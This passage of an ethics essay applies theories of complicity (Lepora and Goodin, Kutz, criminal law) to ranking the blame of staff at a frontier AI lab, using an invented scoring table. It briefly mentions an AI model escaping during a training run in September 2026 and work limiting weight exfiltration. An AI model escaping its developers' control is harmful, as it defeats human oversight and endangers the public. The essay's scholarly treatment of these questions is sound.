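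The trap is also less of a problem for one engineer than for a company. Rivals would gain a great deal if Anthropic stopped training, but they would gain nothing if the network engineer left, because somebody else would replace the next faulty switch. For the same reason, her staying does little for the careful lab. She has to discount the good she does by as much as she discounts the harm, so she can't excuse her part in the race by saying she is replaceable and then justify her job by saying the lab depends on her. Only an engineer who would be very hard to replace can claim that the lab's safety work depends on her, and she has to accept the same share of any blame.

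Some engineers argue that it matters who would replace them. If everyone who worries about AI leaves, nobody on the team will object to a reckless training run. This gives concerned staff a reason to stay, provided that they do object. But the job may change their views first, because it is uncomfortable to work every day on something they disapprove of, and easier to change their minds than to start a new career.

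Owning shares makes this worse. Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, but he recognised that the shares might still distort his judgment. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was willing to take shares when his work might one day lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. The same question applies to a run lead, who may have to decide whether to stop a run that the value of her own shares depends on.

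### Wrong in one respect and right overall

If the race is wrong, then on Lepora and Goodin's view the engineer has contributed to a wrong even if the careful-lab argument succeeds, though she may have been right to contribute. They hold that contributing to somebody else's wrong counts against an act even when its good intentions and good results outweigh that contribution. They object to people who claim they did nothing wrong because their own motives were pure.

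The longest example in Lepora and Goodin's book concerns the camps in Zaire to which more than a million people fled after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and took a share of the food and medicine. Aid workers who stayed were helping these men, but leaving meant abandoning sick people, most of whom had killed nobody. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in November 1994, while other sections stayed for many more months. Under Lepora and Goodin's framework, an aid worker could rightly stay, as long as she admitted that some of the supplies she brought in went to murderers.

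Training engineers have a weaker justification than the aid workers, who had done nothing to create the danger. Patients in the camps could also have died within days if the doctors had left, whereas the benefits of a careful lab are distant and uncertain. If an engineer thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that her work is a terrible mistake, it is worth doing on average only if the harm when she is wrong is less than three times the good when she is right. The people who would suffer that harm have not agreed to the risk.

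If she goes ahead anyway, she should try to do less of the wrong she has accepted, for instance by choosing work that helps with containment when she can, and she should not tell outsiders that the risk is small when she doesn't believe it. She also needs to know what would change her mind. Coxon stayed in pretraining for three years because he expected governments to step in, and he left when he stopped expecting it. An engineer who says she is there only because her lab is more careful than the others should be able to say what the lab would have to do to make her leave.

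## How their blame compares with that of other roles

Everyone at a careful lab can use the careful-lab argument, including the training engineers, the executive who releases the model and the colleague who tests it. The argument justifies either all of their jobs or none of them, so their relative blame depends on what each of them contributed, knew and wanted.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin combine these things in a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives it as:

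blame = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

RF, the responsibility factor, is zero if the person fails any of the three minimum conditions for complicity. These concern voluntariness, knowledge of the contribution and knowledge of the wrong.

BF is the badness of the principal wrong, which is separate from how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, a set of reading notes, quotes an example in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills a woman, and Jim complies. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. By the same reasoning, an engineer's score isn't lowered by her chief executive having an excuse, such as being lied to about the test results, because the release was just as bad.

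CF, the contribution factor, covers the centrality, proximity and irreversibility of a person's contribution, when she acted, whether she helped make the plan, and how closely she fitted her work to other people's. SP is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Because RF appears in both halves of the formula, a person with no responsibility gets no blame, however much she contributed. On this view, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but isn't to blame for it.

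A person can also be to blame without wanting the wrong to happen. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, quotes the book's example of a wife who drugs her husband so that he sleeps while she sees her lover. Her doctor knows the plan and prescribes the drugs for a huge fee, but he would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. He doesn't share her purpose, so his SP is zero, but the first half of the formula still makes him blameworthy. If a company's release is wrong, a network engineer who works only for the money and would be just as happy if nothing were ever released is likewise to blame.

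If frontier development is not wrong, BF is zero and there is no wrongful purpose to share, so everyone scores zero. The formula also leaves out any good a person does, which Lepora and Goodin weigh separately.

### Four people at one lab

Suppose a lab wrongly releases a dangerous model, and set BF at 1. The scores below are invented.

| Role | RF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run lead | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
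| Cluster network engineer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Evaluator who clears the release | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Executive who orders the release | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.40 |

The run lead's score is 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.81, which is twice the evaluator's and about four times the network engineer's. The network engineer's RF is low because she knows little about what the run is for. If she could easily have found out and chose not to, her RF should be 1, which raises her score to 0.40, the same as the evaluator's.

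If closeness to harm counts for more, the run lead's CF might drop to 0.2, because reinforcement learning, testing and the decision to release all come after her work. If she also enjoys building large models and hardly cares whether her lab beats its rivals, her SP might be 0.1. With both changes, her score falls to 0.27, below the evaluator's 0.40, which ought to rise because the evaluator acts so close to the release. The run lead would still score above 0.40 with only the lower CF (0.45) or only the lower SP (0.63).

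These figures illustrate how the parts of the formula fit together and are not measurements. Even setting BF at 1 affects the result, although all four people contributed to the same wrong, because BF multiplies only the first half of the formula. A larger BF therefore makes contribution count for more relative to purpose. With BF at 1, the run lead, who has a CF of 0.2 and an SP of 0.3, scores 0.45, slightly more than the evaluator's 0.40. With BF at 2, she scores 0.63 and the evaluator scores 0.72, though nobody has behaved any differently. There is no agreed unit of badness that would show whether 1 or 2 is right.

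The formula can also give silly results for people who contribute very little. A receptionist who wants the lab to win the race as much as the executive does, and knows as much about the danger, has an RF of 1 and an SP of 0.5. If her CF is 0.01, she scores 0.51, more than the evaluator. If her work contributed nothing, Lepora and Goodin would not call her complicit and the formula wouldn't apply. It seems wrong that such a tiny contribution makes so much difference, so a user of the formula might sensibly multiply SP by the size of the contribution too.

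The executive's 1.40 has a different problem, which is that Lepora and Goodin designed the formula for people who only contribute to a wrong, while someone who orders a wrongful release commits it. They treat committing a wrong, alone or with others, as worse than contributing to it, other things being equal. So the executive belongs at the top of the table, but the gap between her and the run lead means even less than the other gaps. If the wrong is reckless racing, the run lead may belong at the top with her.

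### Ranking the roles without numbers

The relevant tests for comparing roles are centrality, proximity, irreversibility, freedom to refuse, knowledge, part in the planning, and shared purpose. People who disagree about how much weight each test deserves can still agree that one role is worse than another if it is at least as bad on every test and worse on at least one.

| Roles | Result | Reason |
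|---|---|---|
| Run lead and network engineer on the same pretraining run | Run lead is worse | They are about equally far from the harm, and she is ahead on planning and knowledge and at least level on the rest |
| Run lead and the buyer who signed for the chips | Run lead is worse | The buyer is further from the harm, easier to replace and less involved in the plan |
| Executive and an evaluator who reported everything she found | Executive is worse | She knows what the evaluator knows and makes the final decision |
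| Run lead and executive | Open | The executive is closer to the harm, but a run lead may be harder to replace and leave more lasting know-how |
| Run lead and evaluator | Open | The evaluator is closer to the harm, but the run lead is more central and helps make the plan |
| Network engineer and evaluator | Open | The evaluator is closer and knows more, but the engineer may care more about winning the race |
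| Network engineer and salesperson | Open | The salesperson is closer to the customer's misuse, but the engineer contributes to every customer's product |

The results depend on ordinary assumptions about each job. If an evaluator hid a dangerous result from the executive, the evaluator would know more than the executive, and it would no longer be clear which of them was more to blame. A network engineer who misconfigured a training environment's internet access rules might be much closer to a harm than her run lead was.

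The scored table looked more decisive because it merged several tests into CF. Its original figures put all four roles in the same order on RF, CF and SP, with only one tie. Some of that order is lost when CF is split into its parts. If the tests were unrelated and no two roles ever tied, three tests would all rank two roles the same way a quarter of the time, but seven tests would do so only once in 64. In practice the tests agree more often than that, because promotion tends to bring more knowledge, more influence over the plan and more savings together.

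When a harm follows a release, people who work after the release are closer to the harm than people who finished before it. The rule can therefore never rank a training engineer as worse than a salesperson for these harms, even if the engineer is far more blameworthy on every other test. It can rank the engineer as worse for an escape during training, like the one in September 2026, in which the sales staff had no part.

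Some colleagues outside training do things that are worse than contributing to a wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. They count as co-principals, who share in committing the wrong, while the researcher who improved the facial-recognition algorithm only contributed to it. A lab employee who adapts a model for a customer she knows to be planning something similar would also be a co-principal, and she would be more to blame than the run lead who trained the model with no such customer in mind.

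A safety researcher may also contribute more than she realises. Lepora and Goodin argue that condoning a wrong makes a person complicit only if it encourages the wrong. If a well-known researcher's presence reassures recruits and regulators about a reckless lab, she has contributed to its recklessness even if she never works on a training run. She may still do more good than harm there.

The order changes if the wrong is narrower. Suppose frontier development is justified, but an evaluator clears one model without finishing the tests and the executive releases it anyway. Of the four, only the evaluator and the executive then have a serious case to answer, because the run lead did nothing wrong in training the model, nor did the network engineer in keeping the cluster running.

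### Criticisms of the book

Reviewers have mostly praised Lepora and Goodin's book. Philippe Calain, in *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’ by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2017), called it dense, precise and rewarding. Slim found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their situation. That seems a fair judgment of the formula, which Lepora and Goodin themselves offer as a "decision heuristic", or rule of thumb.

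In *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, Slim also expected some readers to find the approach too liberal or too concerned with consequences, and many to want a more absolute position on certain governments or on businesses such as gambling, pornography and abortion clinics. Somebody who puts frontier labs in that class will think it pointless to compare a run lead with an evaluator, because neither should work there. But even people with absolute views about an industry usually blame its owners more than its cleaners, and they need some way to explain why.

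In *Complicity and torture* (2017), the philosopher Henry Shue accepts that it can sometimes be right to contribute to someone else's wrong, but he disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about doctors whose patients are being tortured. They think a doctor should treat such a patient if the patient asks for it, even if this makes the doctor complicit in the torture. Shue objects that torturers may aim to reduce their victims to a childlike state in which they can no longer make such a decision.

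Lepora and Goodin accept that this can happen but deny that it gives the doctor a reason to refuse. She would be abandoning the patient, and treating his request as meaningless might reinforce what the torturers were trying to make him believe. In that case her refusal would itself contribute to the torture. An evaluator can face a much milder version of this problem. If she refuses to test a model because she disapproves of the company, and the company releases it untested, her refusal has made the release more dangerous, so she can't assume that doing nothing is always blameless.

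In a 2016 reply to two other commentators, Peter French and Steven Ratner, Lepora and Goodin discussed whether to judge contributions in advance, as their book does, or in hindsight. Judging in hindsight would be lenient on most engineers, because most training runs lead to no disaster, and harsh on the few whose model the gang happened to use. It also wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to start the next run.

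Blame may be the wrong thing for that engineer to ask about. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review of a book by Gregory Mellema, points out that people deciding whether to help with a wrong want to know if helping would be justified. An excuse would remove the blame without answering that question. A network engineer with a visa problem may have a good excuse for staying and still want to know whether she ought to leave. She can't settle that with a low score on the formula, since even a small contribution needs some justification.

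### Kutz on taking part

Being replaceable excuses the training engineer less on Christopher Kutz's rival account. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz holds that people are answerable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. The lab could have replaced the network engineer within hours, but on his view she is still answerable for the model's training because she meant to do her share of it.

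Kutz's account works best in cases where no individual makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who collects money from hundreds of criminals to hire an assassin. He receives far more than he needs, so no single donation is necessary for the murder, and one donor's money might even go unspent. Bazargan-Forward thinks that donor is still liable for the murder, and that this is hard to explain with an account based on causation.

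Many people at a lab, like these donors, do work that turns out to make no difference. Suppose a researcher spends six months on a new way of mixing the training data, but the run lead decides to use a colleague's method instead. On Kutz's account, she took part in producing the model as much as the colleague did. Lepora and Goodin can reach a similar result, because when she started there was a real chance that the lab would need her work. Bazargan-Forward doubts that raising the probability of a harm is enough to make someone liable if her work turns out to have changed nothing.

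*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the causal view against Kutz. Holding someone to account for an event normally assumes that what she did and intended helps explain why it happened. If nothing about her helps explain it, it is hard to see the point of holding her responsible. This objection is strong in the case of the unused research but weaker in the case of the repaired switch, because the engineer's repair helps explain why the run was going again by morning, even if somebody else would have made it later.

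Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, also argues that an objection to Kutz's account favours Lepora and Goodin's. The two accounts differ more about shoppers than about employees, who clearly take part in the company's work.

On Kutz's account, the blame training engineers bear depends on what they are taking part in. If the wrong is reckless racing, the people who train the models take part in it, as do those who raise the money, sell the product and write the announcements. All of them are answerable for the race, and being indispensable to it doesn't make anyone more answerable than the others. If the wrong is the attack on the hospital, the network engineer did not take part in it, because she and the gang had no common project. Lawson's version requires only knowing participation, so it would cover an engineer who claims that she only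 ever intended to fix networks.

Lepora and Goodin come closer to Kutz on wrongs that people commit together. They hold that everyone who literally cooperates in a wrong shares responsibility for the outcome, and that each of them bears it in full. So a run lead and an executive who plan a reckless run together can't each claim only half of the responsibility.

People can be to blame for the same thing to different degrees. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of a person's blame (what she is to blame for) from its degree. Scope grows when members of a group share intentions, influence one another and know that they all know what is going on. A frontier lab has a lot of all three, so its staff may be to blame for unusually many of one another's contributions. Degree is mostly under the person's own control. The receptionist and the executive might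 both be to blame for the race, but the executive far more so.

Bazargan-Forward thinks Kutz is on the right track, but bases liability on authorisation. If someone agrees to act at your request towards a goal that you set, you can be liable for what they foreseeably do to reach it, even if you didn't cause them to do it. At a lab, this liability would fall mostly on senior people, because the executive sets the goal for the run lead, the run lead sets goals for the researchers, and the network engineer probably sets goals for nobody. So even an account that ignores how much difference each person makes can give a reason to blame senior people for more.

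### What criminal courts ask

Criminal courts have to decide who is a principal and who is only an accessory. The International Criminal Court has tried to do this by asking how much the crime depended on each person. In 2012 it convicted Thomas Lubanga, the leader of a Congolese militia, of recruiting and using child soldiers. The judges held that a co-perpetrator, someone who commits a crime jointly with others, must have made an "essential contribution" to it.

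The court requires a smaller contribution to convict an accessory. In 2014 it convicted Germain Katanga, who commanded another militia, of helping a group that attacked the village of Bogoro. He helped mainly by arranging the group's supply of weapons. His contribution had to be significant, but the prosecution did not have to show that the attack would have failed without it.

By these standards, if a lab's training run were a crime, a run lead whom the lab could not replace might count as a co-perpetrator, while the network engineer would be an accessory at most. But the test raises the same difficulties that philosophers have with essentiality. For instance, no single vote was essential to the seven directors' unanimous decision. Adrian Fulford, one of the three judges in Lubanga's case, objected that asking whether a contribution was essential makes judges guess what would have happened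 without it.

American and English law mostly avoid this problem by not ranking the parties. Bazargan-Forward explains that once the prosecution proves someone was an accomplice, the law generally treats her as if she had committed the crime herself. *The Contribution of Complicity* argues that an accessory who assists or encourages a crime must contribute significantly to it, though the crime need not depend on her help. Someone who procures a crime must have caused it, in the sense that it would not have happened without her. The network engineer's repair might meet the first standard but probably not the second.

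Under Anglo-American law, a person can be an accomplice even if the principal doesn't know she exists. In Bazargan-Forward's example, a woman with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and distracts a passing police car by pretending to need help. The robbers never notice her, but she is complicit because she wanted them to succeed and helped them. The hospital gang has never heard of the network engineer either, but the legal case against her would usually fail because she doesn't want the gang to succeed.

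The comparison with criminal law has limits. Training a large model is not a crime, so nobody can be an accessory to it. The International Criminal Court tries a small number of people, mostly commanders and politicians, for atrocities that have already happened. It has had no reason to work out how to divide blame among 200 engineers who did repairs, testing and scheduling. A court also needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone, and few people would want to require that much proof before criticising a colleague.

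The legal labels are also a poor guide to how much blame someone deserves. Lubanga, a principal, received 14 years in prison, and Katanga, an accessory, received 12. They had committed different crimes, so the sentences aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a judge can think an accessory deserves nearly as long in prison as a principal. Similarly, calling the executive a wrongdoer and the run lead her accomplice would establish what each of them did, but not how much more one was to blame than the other.

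### Differences within the training team

Within the training team, the rule that uses no numbers ranks the run lead as more to blame than the network engineer, which is one of its clearest results. It can't rank either of them against the evaluator. The invented scores also differ more within the team. The run lead's score of 0.81 is 0.61 higher than the network engineer's, and the gap between the run lead and the evaluator is 0.41.

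Averages for whole departments would hide how much blame varies within them. Suppose a training team has one run lead who scores 0.81 and nine network engineers who score 0.20 each, for an average of about 0.26. The evaluation team has one person who clears releases, with a score of 0.40, and nine who run the tests, with 0.15 each, for an average of 0.175. The training team's average is about 0.09 higher, but the gap between its run lead and its network engineers is 0.61, about seven times as large. An outsider who knew only that someone worked in training would know very little about how much she was to blame.

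Seniority explains part of the difference in blame, because senior staff do more of the planning. But two people with the same title can also differ a great deal. One pretraining researcher keeps asking for a filter on dangerous biology after her manager says no, while another has never wondered what is in the data. One network engineer spends most of the year limiting what can leave the machines that hold the weights, and another spends it making the next run faster. If frontier development is good, their shares of the credit vary just as much.

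People also move between departments but remain responsible for their earlier work. Coxon was a safety researcher when he resigned, but nearly all his work had been in pretraining.
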